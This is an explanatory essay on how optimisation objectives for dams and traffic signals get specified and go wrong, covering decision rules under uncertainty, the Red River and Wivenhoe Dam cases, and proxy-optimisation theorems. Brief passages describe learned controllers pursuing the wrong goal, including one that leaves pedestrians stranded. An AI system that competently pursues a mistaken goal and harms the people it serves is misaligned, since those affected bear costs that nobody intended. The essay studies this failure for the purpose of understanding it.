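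An operator may have to treat other agencies' decisions as fixed even when the government above it can influence them. Almost half of the Red River basin lies outside Vietnam, so decisions made upstream can change how much water reaches the country's dams. A Vietnamese operator has to plan around those decisions, but its government can negotiate about them. An operator may also have to accept prices that its government sets. In *Rival framings* (2017), Quinn, Reed and colleagues maximise the energy that four Red River dams produce and leave out its price, because the Vietnamese government fixes it. If the price varied by the hour, the same objective could favour releasing water when electricity sells for less.

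### Four rules for an uncertain year

Suppose the invented dam has only two kinds of year, and one year in five is wet. The totals below add up the results for the farmers, the town and the fishery:

| Plan | Dry year | Wet year | Average | Lowest total | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (full) | 180 | 55 | 155 | 55 | 78 |
| B (balanced) | 160 | 125 | 153 | 125 | 20 |
| C (drawn down) | 138 | 133 | 137 | 133 | 42 |

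Write $U(\pi,x)$ for the total that plan $\pi$ achieves in weather $x$, and $p(x)$ for the probability of that weather. The *expected value* rule is

$$\max_\pi \sum_x p(x)\,U(\pi,x)$$

and it selects plan A. This rule suits decisions that repeat often, but somebody has to know the probabilities. Plans A and B tie when the chance of a wet year is 2/9, which is only slightly more than one in five. An operator whose fifty years of records include ten wet years would choose A, and one whose records include twelve would choose B. Chance alone could easily produce that difference.

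A *limit on the chance of failure* keeps the average but rules out plans that fail too often:

$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}[U(\pi,x)] \quad \text{subject to } P\big(U(\pi,x) < u_{\min}\big) \le \varepsilon.$$

If failure means a total below 100 and the limit $\varepsilon$ is 10%, the rule excludes plan A, which fails in one year out of five, and selects B, which has the better average of the other two. If failure means a total below 130, only C qualifies. This rule suits a public body that has to meet a stated standard of protection, but it ignores how bad a failure is. The period also matters, because a limit of 1% a year allows an 18% chance of at least one failure in twenty years.

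The *worst-case* rule needs no probabilities:

$$\max_\pi \min_x U(\pi,x).$$

The rule selects C, whose lowest total is 133. It would still select C even if a wet year came only once a century, although A would then average about 179 and C about 138. The rule also needs a list of the weather conditions to consider, because one can always imagine a worse flood.

*Regret* is the difference between what a plan achieves and what the best plan for that weather would have achieved. The rule of smallest maximum regret is

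$$\min_\pi \max_x \Big[\max_{\pi'} U(\pi',x) - U(\pi,x)\Big].$$

In a dry year, A is the best plan, B falls 20 points short of it and C falls 42 short. In a wet year, C is the best plan, B falls 8 short and A falls 78 short. The rule therefore selects B, which is never more than 20 points short of the best plan.

The weakness of regret is that it depends on which plans are being compared. Suppose somebody proposes a plan E that scores 50 in a dry year and 200 in a wet one. Its maximum regret is 130, so the rule doesn't select it. But adding E raises the maximum regret to 75 for B and 67 for C, so the rule now selects C instead of B.

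### What a forecast is worth

All four rules so far require the operator to commit to one plan before knowing anything about the year. With a perfect forecast, the operator could use A in dry years and C in wet ones, raising the average from 155 to 170.6.

Real forecasts are less reliable. Suppose one is right 80% of the time, in dry and wet years alike. Because wet years are rare, half of its wet-year warnings are false alarms, so B, the balanced plan, gives the best average result after a warning. After a dry-year forecast, the chance of a wet year is only about 6%, so A is best. Choosing plans this way gives an average of 163 and achieves about half of the gain from a perfect forecast.

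An operator who uses forecasts needs a policy for how to act on each one. The objective also has to allow for false alarms, because water released before a storm that never comes may be gone for the season.

### Keeping luck out of the reward

Rain also makes it harder to learn which plan is better. Suppose a learning program tries plan C in a dry year and scores 138, then tries plan B in a wet year and scores 125. Plan C looks better by 13 points because of the weather, but B is better by 16 on average.

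*Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen, 2018) shows how to avoid this. In one example, a mobile phone network's reward is minus the number of users with poor service. That number depends on the network's settings, but also on news, special events and traffic accidents.

They divide the state into an exogenous part $x$, such as the weather, and a part $e$ that actions can affect, such as the water level. The division is valid if

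$$P(e',x' \mid e,x,a) = P(x' \mid x)\,P(e' \mid e,x,a)$$

where $e'$ and $x'$ are the values at the next step and $a$ is the action. Tomorrow's weather may depend on today's weather but not on the water level or the release. Tomorrow's water level may depend on all three. The reward also has to be a sum:

$$r = r_{exo}(x) + r_{end}(e,x,a).$$

The expected total reward under the best policy then splits in the same way, into $V_{exo}(x) + V_{end}(e,x)$. No action can change $V_{exo}$, so a policy that maximises $V_{end}$ is also optimal for the whole problem, and the program can ignore $V_{exo}$ while it learns.

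At the dam, one way to make the split is to treat plan B's total in each kind of year as the part due to the weather. That part is 160 in a dry year and 125 in a wet one. What remains is:

| Plan | Dry year | Wet year |
|---|---|---|
| A | +20 | −70 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| C | −22 | +8 |

The program that tried C in a dry year and B in a wet one now gets −22 for C and 0 for B, so B scores higher. The change removes only the rain's own contribution to the reward. The program still needs to observe the rain, because the best plan depends on it.

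Removing that contribution can save a lot of trial runs. Dietterich and colleagues use a standard inequality to show that

$$N \ge \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\delta\,\epsilon^2}$$

runs are enough to estimate a policy's average total reward to within $\epsilon$, with a chance of at most $\delta$ of a larger error. Here $G$ is the total reward from one run. To estimate plan A's average to within 10 points with a 5% chance of a larger error, the program needs 500 simulated seasons with the full reward but only 260 with the weather part removed.

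For plan C the number rises, from one season to 29. Plan C's total hardly varies with the weather, so subtracting something that does vary makes the reward noisier. Dietterich and colleagues prove that removing the exogenous part lowers the required number only if

$$\mathrm{Var}(G_{exo}) > -2\,\mathrm{Cov}(G_{exo},G_{end}).$$

The split can backfire when a policy does relatively well in exactly the conditions that are bad for everyone. In the experiments, the split speeds up learning a great deal on some problems but not on others.

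The proof that the best policy stays the same applies only to expected totals. Using the worst-case rule on the second table would mean choosing B instead of C, because B's lowest score is 0 and C's is −22. The regret rule deliberately includes a similar subtraction. The best total available in each kind of weather, which no plan can change, is subtracted from each plan's total, and the plans are then compared by their worst results.

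### Treating as fixed what the system can change

The opposite mistake is to treat something as exogenous when the system affects it. Traffic is the standard example. Planners use the term *induced demand* for the extra trips people make because travel has become easier. The economists Gilles Duranton and Matthew Turner found in 2011 that driving on interstate highways in American cities rose roughly in proportion to the lanes available. Retiming signals adds much less capacity than building lanes, so it probably increases driving by less, but it still increases it.

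Suppose 1,000 cars an hour wait an average of 60 seconds at a junction, and new signal timings would cut that to 45 seconds if traffic stayed the same. The quicker route then attracts 200 more cars an hour, and the average wait settles at 55 seconds.

| | Cars per hour | Average wait | Total wait per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 60 s | 60,000 s |
| Predicted with fixed traffic | 1,000 | 45 s | 45,000 s |
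| After drivers respond | 1,200 | 55 s | 66,000 s |

The new timings succeed if the objective is to reduce the average wait, but fail if it is to reduce the total wait. Neither measure includes the benefit of the 200 extra trips to the people who make them, or the harm to the people who live along the road.

A fall in demand can make a bad service look good. Suppose 80 pedestrians an hour wait 20 seconds at a crossing and another 20 wait two minutes, for an average of 40 seconds. If the 20 people with the long wait stop using the crossing, the average falls to 20 seconds and the total wait falls by 60%, although nobody's wait has become shorter. The objective could penalize each lost trip at least as heavily as the wait that drove the person away. The operator would then need a survey or an earlier count to estimate lost trips, because a sensor at the crossing can't detect people who no longer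 come.

A controller can't learn about either effect from a simulator that fixes demand in advance. Varying demand at random, as Poudel and colleagues did for the campus road, prepares a controller for busy days but not for traffic that responds to its decisions.

In a traffic simulation by Corazza and colleagues, a particular sequence of events permanently worsens congestion, and the controller's own actions can bring that sequence about. A controller that treats the change as random has no incentive to avoid causing it. Their program infers the sequence from signs that can occur only before the change or only after it, and it performed as well as a program that was given the cause from the start. But the designers have to supply those signs, so they need to suspect that such a change is possible.

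Automatic tests may miss slow effects. Dietterich and colleagues' method can search recorded data for exogenous variables by checking whether a variable's next value depends on the system's actions once its present value is known. The check allows a small amount of dependence. If better signals increase traffic by 20% over a year, the growth is spread over more than three million ten-second steps, and the effect at each step could easily be too small to detect.

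### Rival framings on the Red River

Details that look purely technical can affect which of the four rules works best. Quinn and colleagues tested this on the Red River dams, which produce hydropower, supply water to farms and protect Hanoi from floods. They wrote the objective in four ways, an approach they call *rival framings*. They searched for good policies under each version, then scored every policy on all four. They also tested the policies on 100 times as many simulated river flows as they had used in the search.

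The most cautious version was meant to reflect the agriculture ministry's wish for conservative policies, particularly on flooding. It used 50 simulated periods of 20 years each:

$$\min_\pi \max_{i=1,\dots,50}\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} F(z_{t,i})$$

where $z_{t,i}$ is the water level in Hanoi on day $t$ of period $i$, $T$ is the number of days in a period, and $F$ is a penalty that climbs steeply above 11.25 metres, an official alarm level. The search looked for policies that kept the penalty low in even the worst of the 50 periods.

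Another version used 1,000 separate years and looked only at each year's highest water level:

$$J = Q_{0.99}\Big[\max_t\,\max(z_{t,i} - 11.25,\ 0)\Big], \qquad J \le 2.15.$$

Here $Q_{0.99}$ is the value that only 1% of years exceed. The search minimised $J$. The limit of 2.15 metres corresponds to a water level of 13.4 metres, the height of Hanoi's dikes, so it limits the chance of failure.

The cautious version was more dangerous, because under several of its policies a flood of the size expected once a century would overtop the dikes. The same policies did well on hydropower because they kept the reservoirs high. One compromise policy kept the large Hoa Binh reservoir full for power and relied on the much smaller Thac Ba reservoir to catch floods. In some floods, the large reservoirs filled and spilled while there was still space elsewhere.

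The formula's use of an average explains much of this. One flood with a penalty of 100 followed by 19 quiet years has the same average as a penalty of 5 every year, so averaging can hide a disaster if a long dry period follows it. The steep penalty was meant to prevent this, but it mainly made the scores erratic. Some policies that looked relatively poor in the search looked relatively good on the larger set of flows, and vice versa.

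This result is stronger evidence against taking the worst of several long-run averages than against the worst-case rule itself. But Quinn and colleagues raise a more general problem, which is that the worst case in a large sample is usually worse than in a small one. When damage has no upper limit, the score therefore depends heavily on how many years someone chose to simulate.

Policies from the 1% version protected Hanoi from floods up to the once-a-century level on both sets of flows. They also kept average flood damage low, although the search hadn't optimized for that. In exchange, they generated less hydropower on average.

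The other two versions used averages for power and irrigation but kept the 1% rule for floods. Their flood protection got worse on the new flows, which suggests the search had fitted the policies too closely to the years it used. To make hydropower steadier, one of these versions also minimised its standard deviation, which penalises unusually good years as well as bad ones. Its steadiest policies produced about as much power in an average year as the 1% version's policies did in a once-a-century bad year.

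The method also works for other disputed parts of an objective. *Exploring distributive justice in water resource allocation*, a thesis on the Conowingo Reservoir in the eastern United States, uses it to compare different ways to measure inequality between water users and add it up over time.

### Promises with conditions

All of the Red River results assume that future flows will resemble those of 1960 to 2010, apart from random variation. Quinn and colleagues chose this assumption to isolate the effect of the formula. A follow-up, *Exploring How Changing Monsoonal Dynamics and Human Pressures Challenge Multi-Reservoir Management* (Quinn, Reed and colleagues, 2018), examines changes in the monsoon and in demand.

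A requirement can state such an assumption openly. Instead of promising that a town will never flood, an operator promises that it won't flood as long as conditions stay within a stated range:

$$x \in X_0 \;\Rightarrow\; z(\pi,x) \le z_{\max}$$

where $X_0$ is the set of conditions that the promise covers, $z$ is the highest water level in the town and $z_{\max}$ is the limit. The Hoa Binh dam follows this logic. Its designers intended it to lower the highest flood peak on record in Hanoi from 14.8 to 13.3 metres, ten centimetres below the top of the dikes. The design implies a promise about floods up to the largest one on record, and none about a larger flood.

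With this form, engineers can test whether the promise holds throughout $X_0$, and everyone can see which risks remain. Stakeholders can then argue about the size of $X_0$, which is easier to discuss than a penalty function.

If an objective requires a result only under a certain condition, that condition has to be something the system can't influence. Otherwise the system could escape the requirement by breaking the condition. Suppose a traffic controller has to keep every wait at a junction under 90 seconds as long as no more than 900 cars an hour arrive. If it also runs the next signal up the road, it could send 950 cars an hour to the junction, and the requirement would no longer apply.

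The operator also needs a rule for conditions outside $X_0$, since those are likely to be the most dangerous. The flood manual for Wivenhoe Dam in Australia had such a rule, and its use in 2011 led to a decade of litigation.

### Wivenhoe Dam, January 2011

Wivenhoe Dam is on the river upstream of Brisbane. Engineers decided its water releases with the help of a computer model of the river, but their manual set priorities much as a written objective would. It ranked five aims: keeping the dam from failing, protecting urban areas, limiting disruption to rural life, having a full water supply when the flood ended, and limiting harm to plants and animals along the river.

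A strict ranking would have let the smallest gain in dam safety outweigh any amount of flooding in the city. The manual avoided this by tying the main aim to the highest water level that the engineers predicted:

| Predicted peak level | Main aim |
|---|---|
| Below 68.5 m | Keep rural bridges downstream open |
| 68.5 to 74 m | Protect urban areas, if possible by keeping the river below 4,000 m³ per second at Moggill, just upstream of the city |
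| Above 74 m | Protect the dam |

The reservoir counted as full at 67 metres, and the space above that was for floods. If the water rose just above 75.7 metres, the first of three embankment sections was designed to wash away, and water would pour out uncontrolled until the level fell back to 67. The 74-metre threshold left a small margin below that point.

The engineers had to predict the peak from the best forecasts available, which had serious limits. According to the NSW Court of Appeal's *Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority t/as Seqwater v Rodriguez & Sons* (2021), the one-day forecast for 9 January was 40 to 60 millimetres of rain, but the gauged areas received between 124 and 210. Four-day forecasts gave more warning but were much vaguer, with a range that day of 75 to 300 millimetres. It also mattered where the rain fell, because about half of the river's catchment lies below the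 dam, where rain adds to the flood in the city but can't be stored.

On the morning of 9 January, the Wivenhoe reservoir stood at 68.54 metres and the engineers were releasing about 1,300 cubic metres of water per second. By the evening of 11 January, it had reached 74.97 metres and they were releasing almost 7,500 to protect the dam. Large areas of Brisbane and Ipswich flooded. Releases from Wivenhoe made up between 39% and 51% of the peak flow at Moggill, according to the Supreme Court of New South Wales' *Judgment Summary* (2019).

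The owner of a flooded sports shop sued on behalf of thousands of people, arguing that the engineers should have released more water earlier. In November 2019 the Supreme Court of New South Wales agreed. It found that the engineers hadn't used rainfall forecasts as the manual required and had put too much weight on keeping rural bridges open. The court called these "systemic failures" to apply the manual, which the engineers had drafted themselves. About A$800 million in compensation was at stake, according to *NSW Supreme Court overturns initial Brisbane Flood class action decision* (2021). The state of Queensland and SunWater, which employed one of the engineers, settled their half of the liability, according to IMF Bentham's *Current Stage of Case*. Seqwater, the dam's owner, appealed.

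In September 2021 the NSW Court of Appeal ruled for Seqwater. It agreed with the trial judge that the engineers had to take forecasts into account and couldn't rely only on rain that had already fallen, but it disagreed about how to predict the peak level. The trial judge had read the manual as requiring the engineers to choose a strategy by assuming that they would release no water. Most of the negligence findings depended on that reading.

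The appeal judges gave the example of a reservoir at 68 metres, with 500 cubic metres per second flowing in and the same amount flowing out for four days. The level won't change. But if the engineers ignore their own releases when predicting the level, they have to count about 172,000 megalitres of extra water in the reservoir. The predicted level then passes 68.5 metres, and their main aim changes from protecting bridges to protecting the city, even though the city is in no danger. The assumption treats the water level as if it depended only on the rain, when it also depends on the releases, which the engineers control.

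The trial judge reasonably worried, however, that including planned releases in the prediction would create a loop. The strategy depends on the predicted level, the predicted level depends on the releases, and the permitted releases depend on the strategy. An engineer who planned large releases would predict a low peak and might end up in a strategy that didn't permit them. Two engineers facing the same storm could also end up with different priorities, whereas using inflow alone would give them the same answer. The appeal judges replied that the engineers repeat the procedure throughout a flood, so each prediction builds on earlier releases, and that no witness had ever come across a flood system that ignored them. Skilled engineers can work with such a loop, but a program would need an explicit rule for which releases to assume and how many days ahead to look.

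The two courts also applied different legal tests. The trial judge asked whether the engineers had taken reasonable care. The appeal judges held that, because Seqwater was a public authority, a Queensland law made it liable only if no authority in its position could have thought its conduct reasonable. The flood victims then lost in the High Court, according to Green Career's *Court rejects dam appeal*.

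Seqwater's victory doesn't show that the releases were the best possible. The trial judge had accepted a simulation in which earlier releases kept the shop dry, partly by drawing the reservoir well below its normal full level. The appeal judges held that the manual allowed but didn't require engineers to go below that level during a flood. Doing so whenever heavy rain was forecast would have wasted drinking water each time the rain fell somewhere else, and the manual gave no figure for how much water the engineers could risk on a forecast.

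## What counts as a wrong objective when people disagree about the goal?

Both courts in the Wivenhoe case judged the engineers largely by the same flood manual, although the courts interpreted it differently. In many disputes about public services, the parties don't even agree on what such a manual should say.

In simulator experiments, researchers avoid this problem by choosing one formula as the "true reward", training a program on another, and measuring how far the results fall short. To do this for a city's traffic signals, someone would first have to decide whose true reward to use. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a list of research priorities for AI safety, calls disagreement over how AI systems should behave "a fundamentally unsolvable problem". It adds that institutions manage such disagreement in accepted ways, such as voting.

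Misspecification is a mismatch between the written objective and the intended one, so somebody's intention has to serve as the reference. That reference could be the mandate that the law or an elected body gave the operator, or each party's own goals. Alternatively, an objective could count as wrong if it leads to results that nearly everyone rejects, or if the people affected had no way to contest it.

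These standards can disagree about a single traffic signal. Suppose an English council retimes a signal with a formula that minimises delay to vehicles:

| | Old average wait | New average wait | Change in total wait per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 people in vehicles | 40 s | 30 s | −9,000 s |
| 100 people on foot | 25 s | 50 s | +2,500 s |

Pedestrians wait twice as long, but people as a whole wait 6,500 seconds less every hour, so the new plan isn't obviously a mistake.

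### The operator's mandate

The council can compare its formula with a legal duty. Section 16 of the *Traffic Management Act 2004* requires local traffic authorities in England and Wales to aim for the "expeditious movement of traffic", as far as is reasonably practicable given their other obligations, policies and objectives. Part 2 of the Act defines "traffic" to include pedestrians, so the duty is broader than the vehicle formula. Gateshead Council accordingly reads it as covering the movement of all road users.

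By this standard the formula is wrong, because it gives pedestrians no weight. The new plan may still be acceptable, since it would also score better than the old one under a formula that counted everyone's wait equally. With 500 pedestrians an hour instead of 100, that would no longer be true, because pedestrians would lose 12,500 seconds and drivers would save only 9,000. The vehicle formula would still rank the new plan first.

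Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, argue that law is a more legitimate guide for AI systems than rules written by companies, because in a democracy it ideally comes from transparent and accountable processes. They also call legal compliance a "lower bound". The traffic duty, for example, is hard to reconcile with giving pedestrians a weight of zero, but it doesn't specify whether a second of a pedestrian's time should count as much as a driver's, half as much or twice as much.

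A mandate can also be one-sided. If an elected council openly and lawfully votes to put cars first, pedestrians can object that the resulting formula is unfair, but it isn't misspecified by the standard of the mandate.

### Each party's own goals

Judged by the parties' own goals, the plan is right for drivers and wrong for pedestrians. Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, turn this kind of disagreement into a score. They treat people and AI systems alike as agents with goals, and define misalignment as the probability that two agents picked at random have incompatible goals. If any two different goals are incompatible, the score is

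$$M = \frac{\sum_{g<g'} 2\,|A_g|\,|A_{g'}|}{|A|\,(|A|-1)}$$

where $|A|$ is the number of agents and $|A_g|$ is the number who hold goal $g$. Zero means no conflict. With two goals, the score approaches 0.5 in a large population that is evenly divided.

Suppose the agents are seven drivers, two pedestrians and the signal controller, which shares the drivers' goal. That puts eight agents on one side and two on the other:

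$$M = \frac{2 \times 8 \times 2}{10 \times 9} \approx 0.36$$

Of the 45 possible pairs, 16 are in conflict, and 14 of those are a driver and a pedestrian. These 14 would be in conflict whatever the controller did, so the score mostly measures how divided the people are. Giving the controller the pedestrians' goal instead raises the score to 0.47.

A fuller version allows for partial conflicts and for agents who care more or less about the subject:

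$$M = \frac{1}{|A|\,(|A|-1)} \sum_{a \ne b} c(g_a, g_b)\,\sqrt{w_a w_b}$$

Here $c$ runs from 0 for compatible goals to 1 for incompatible ones, and $w_a$ is how much agent $a$ cares, also from 0 to 1. Suppose all the weights are 1 and a controller that balances the two groups is in half-conflict ($c = 0.5$) with everybody. It scores 0.41, which is worse than the 0.36 for a controller that sides with the drivers. Anyone who used this score as a target would tend to favour the majority. Leaving the pedestrians out of the population would improve the score further, to zero.

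Kierans and colleagues say the score describes misalignment but doesn't measure whether an agent's actions turn out well or badly for that agent. It is more useful for finding where parties disagree, because analysts can calculate it separately for each topic. In one example, a shopper, a retailer and the retailer's recommendation software have a misalignment score of 0.09 on groceries but 0.42 on household goods, where the software encourages impulse purchases.

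Averaging over subjects can hide the one that matters most. In another example, a self-driving car and a pedestrian both want to avoid eight kinds of event, but may conflict over how to do so. If they conflict completely, the example's weights give the pair a score of 0.70 on collisions with pedestrians but only 0.21 on average, because the pedestrian cares much less about the other seven. Kierans and colleagues estimated the pedestrian's weights themselves, so the scores illustrate the method and don't measure real opinions.

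### Results that nearly everyone rejects

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, ask where to draw the line between an AI system that is "not very well aligned" and one that is misaligned. They draw it at human survival because their subject is the risk of human extinction. More generally, they suggest that when a system has many stakeholders, people may find it easier to agree on what "misaligned" means than on what "aligned" means. People with diverse values may never agree on what an aligned system would do, but nearly all of them may agree that certain outcomes are worse than the present situation.

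Nearly everyone would reject a traffic signal that gives an older person too little time to cross or traps ambulances in a queue. An objective that leads to such results is wrong, whatever people think about cars. The council's new plan passes this test because most people at the junction are drivers, who prefer it to the old plan.

This standard is narrow, but an operator can use it early, by writing constraints against the worst results before people agree on the weights. The standard can fail to protect a small group. If a new layout makes the crossing unusable for blind pedestrians but nobody else, the objective counts as wrong only if everyone else objects on their behalf. Comparing results with the present situation can also leave existing problems in place. If pedestrians have always waited three minutes, a plan that keeps them waiting three minutes is no worse than the status quo.

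Critch and Krueger list the safe and equitable distribution of electricity among the tasks that several institutions might want to govern together. They argue that a committee drawn from different institutions would be less likely to take risks that a single institution might accept, although it could also fall into groupthink.

### A chance to contest the objective

*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) separates two reasons why a designer may not know what objective to write. One is *normative uncertainty*, where the system still has to learn something about its environment to behave optimally. The other is *normative indeterminacy*, where the specification is incomplete because no prior standard or consensus exists.

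We may be uncertain how much pedestrians dislike waiting, but a survey could measure it. The weight their dislike should get relative to that of drivers is indeterminate, because a survey would produce many different answers and no rule for choosing between them.

Dobbe and colleagues take the term "hard choice" from the philosopher Ruth Chang. A choice is hard in this sense when neither option is better and they aren't equal either, but it may still matter very much which one you choose. Chang had individuals in mind. Dobbe and colleagues argue that with many stakeholders such choices become political, because the parties differ in their interests and in their power. They expect hard choices at four stages of a system's development:

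| Stage | Dilemma | Example at the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Include more people, or reach a decision | Do shopkeepers and residents of nearby streets take part? |
| Choice of features | Leave something out, or represent it badly | Does the system ignore pedestrians, or judge their number by button presses? |
| Optimisation | Meet the specification, or work well in practice | Does a plan that meets its targets in a simulator also work on the street? |
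| Integration | Let people leave, or give them a say | Can a pedestrian avoid the junction, or get its timing changed? |

One proposal is that people should be able to opt out of a system and also have a say in how it runs. Someone who has to cross a road controlled by the system to get to work can't realistically opt out, so having a say matters more for them.

The framework also requires designers to settle in advance anything the system can't work without, and to leave everything else for stakeholders to judge. For the signal, designers would have to settle how long people need to cross. The weight on pedestrians' time is a harder case, because stakeholders dispute it but the controller can't run without one. One compromise is for the council to publish a provisional weight and give people a way to challenge it.

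If dissent persists, Dobbe and colleagues want to keep the option of not building the system. Not building it isn't neutral either, since the existing timer would stay in place with whatever priorities its settings imply.

By this standard, the council's objective is wrong if pedestrians had no way to contest it, even if the timings would have survived a challenge. In *West Dulwich Action Group v London Borough of Lambeth* (2025), the High Court applied a related test to a south London traffic scheme that involved no AI. The scheme used trial orders to restrict vehicles in a residential area. In the consultation, 67.5% of those who answered a question about how they felt were unhappy or very unhappy. Some businesses never received Lambeth's letters, and many of the questions were about how the scheme should work, not whether it should exist.

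The judge still found the consultation lawful, because it hadn't gone "clearly and radically wrong" as a whole. But the decision was unlawful because the council failed to consider a 53-page presentation from opponents, which included accident data and survey results, despite assurances that it would. The council pointed out that people could still object during the trial, but the judge held that a later opportunity to object doesn't excuse flaws in the earlier decision. A council that sets a provisional weight would probably also have to consider objections before it switches the signal on.

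The court ordered the council to remove the scheme, although the ruling didn't concern its effectiveness or impact, according to the BBC's *Lambeth LTN to be removed immediately, court rules*. One supporter, who thought the scheme had made the streets much safer, hoped the council could correct the fault and bring it back. A purely procedural standard can reject a good plan in this way, and it can also approve a bad one if everybody had a fair chance to oppose it.

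The mandate is probably the most practical reference for an engineer, who can compare the formula with its text. Where the mandate is vague, the engineer still needs the other standards. Constraints can rule out results that nearly everyone rejects, and a fair procedure can settle the remaining weights.

### Other reasons for a longer wait

Suppose the council decides that its mandate is to count everyone's waiting time equally, but pedestrians at the retimed signal still wait 50 seconds instead of 25. The cause may be the formula or one of several other things, and each leaves different evidence.

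The longer wait may be a deliberate trade-off. With 100 pedestrians an hour, the plan reduces total waiting, so it serves the council's goal even though pedestrians wait longer. The best evidence of a deliberate trade-off would be a document from before the decision that predicts the longer wait, approved by someone with the authority to accept it. Reasons given only after people complain are much weaker evidence. In Boston, the superintendent admitted in a letter after the protests that there was more disruption than the district had intended, which is evidence against a deliberate trade-off.

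A bad forecast is easier to identify than a wrong objective. If the engineers expected 100 pedestrians an hour and 500 came, the plan adds 3,500 seconds of waiting every hour. They can rerun the formula with the correct number. They will now reject the plan if the formula counts everyone, but still select it if the formula counts only vehicles.

The optimiser may also have missed a better plan. Suppose another set of timings would keep the drivers' wait at 30 seconds and cut the pedestrians' wait to 35. If those timings score better on the written formula, the search was at fault. But the two plans tie on the vehicle formula, so even a perfect optimiser could choose the worse one.

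A system that has learned a different goal from the one its designers wrote is harder to recognise. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, show that a program can learn the wrong goal even when the specification is correct. It performs well in training, then competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of a program that competently collected keys in a test, although most were no longer useful for opening boxes.

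A signal controller could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the walk signal comes on with the side road's green light, and pedestrians in the simulator always arrive when cars arrive on the side road. The controller could earn a high reward by responding only to the cars. On a Sunday with no cars on the side road, it might leave a crowd waiting to cross.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that such errors tend to arise when several possible rewards fit the training situations equally well, and that a flawed written objective can produce similar failures. Engineers can tell the two apart by scoring the Sunday behaviour on the written formula. The controller learned the wrong goal if the formula counts pedestrians and gives a poor score, but the formula itself is wrong if it counts only vehicles and gives a perfect score. A solver that works directly from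 the formula can't fail by learning a different goal, because it doesn't learn one.

Both faults can occur together, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out, and fixing something other than the goal can then make matters worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes a system that plans with a biased estimate of the reward, and so pursues the wrong goal more competently as its predictions improve. At the junction, better forecasts of car arrivals could help a vehicle-only controller find more occasions when a few extra seconds of green would help cars. If pedestrians wait longer after the forecasts improve, the engineers should suspect that the goal is wrong.

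## What happens when a wrong objective is optimised?

If a traffic signal's timing formula counts only vehicles, pedestrians may still get tolerable crossing times for years, as long as nobody optimises the timings very hard. The engineer who set them by habit probably left some time for walking, although nothing in the formula called for it. An optimiser that uses the same formula will give that time to vehicles as soon as it can.

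### Ninety seconds of green

Suppose that cars, buses and walkers each need their own phase at a junction and share 90 seconds of green per cycle. Each group values its time by the square root, so its first ten seconds are worth more than the next ten. If $c$, $b$ and $w$ are the seconds for each group, the intended objective is to maximise

$$U = \sqrt{c} + \sqrt{b} + \sqrt{w} \quad \text{with } c + b + w \le 90.$$

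The written objective leaves out the last term.

| Green for cars, buses, walkers | Score without walkers | Full score |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 50 | 8.9 | 16.0 |
| 30, 30, 30 | 11.0 | 16.4 |
| 40, 40, 10 | 12.6 | 15.8 |
| 45, 45, 0 | 13.4 | 13.4 |

Moving from (40, 40, 10) to (45, 45, 0) takes away the walkers' last 10 seconds. This raises the score that omits walkers from 12.6 to 13.4 but lowers the full score from 15.8 to 13.4. If walkers start with 50 seconds, however, the first cuts to their time raise both scores. An operator who checked the full score at that stage would conclude that the formula that omits walkers works.

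Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this. They describe the world by $L$ attributes that people care about, such as each group's green time. The full score $U$ is continuous and rises with every attribute. The attributes compete for a shared resource, so a constraint $C(s) \le 0$ limits them, and $C$ also rises with every attribute. Each attribute $i$ has a lowest possible value $b_i$. The proxy objective rises with every attribute it includes, but it includes fewer than $L$ of them. The optimiser keeps improving the proxy score until it approaches the best one available. If the process settles at some state $s^*$, then

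$$s^*_k = b_k \quad \text{for every omitted attribute } k.$$

To prove this, suppose walkers still had one second of green when the optimisation ended. Taking that second away from them would not lower the proxy score, and giving it to cars would raise the score. The process therefore had not reached the best proxy score.

This holds for any optimisation method, but only when pedestrians and traffic compete for time. At many junctions pedestrians cross alongside parallel traffic, so the same seconds serve both and the optimiser gains nothing by taking them away. The result also depends on the lowest crossing time allowed. If a constraint guarantees pedestrians seven seconds, the optimiser stops at (41.5, 41.5, 7), with a full score of 15.5 instead of 13.4. Pedestrians who have a constraint but no term in the objective can therefore expect to get only the minimum.

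Zhang and colleagues simulated something close to this in Melbourne. Adding a green wave to the fixed Webster timings, which also ignore pedestrians, cut average vehicle delay by 16–23% in four traffic scenarios. Average pedestrian waits hardly changed in three of them, but rose from 205 to 351 seconds in the morning school period. Total delay to all travellers still fell in that period, so someone who counts every person's time equally would prefer the green wave.

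### How much harm?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that, for any score $u$, however low, optimising an incomplete proxy will eventually push the full score to $u$ or below, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The theorem requires that, for every $u$, the states that satisfy the constraint and score at least $u$ form a *compact* set. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or scores below $u$.

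The junction doesn't meet this condition, because neither green time nor the score can go below zero. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth argues that the condition is too strong because it excludes every case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get. He also argues that it is too weak, because even where it holds, an omitted attribute may reach its lowest possible value before any harm is done.

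Neth's replacement, *Actual Balance*, compares the result with the starting point. It requires that some omitted concern starts above its minimum, and that every possible state with that concern at its minimum is worse than the start. This condition holds from (40, 40, 10), because the best full score with no time for walkers is 13.4, below the starting score. It fails from (80, 8, 2), where the full score is only 13.2, so optimising for cars and buses alone improves the score slightly even though walkers lose their last two seconds. A wrong objective is therefore most dangerous where the existing service is reasonably balanced. Neth points out that none of these results shows how long the harm takes to appear.

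Including every concern isn't enough either. Suppose the formula counts all three groups but treats every second of green as equally valuable, with a tiny bonus for cars:

$$\tilde U = 1.01\,c + b + w.$$

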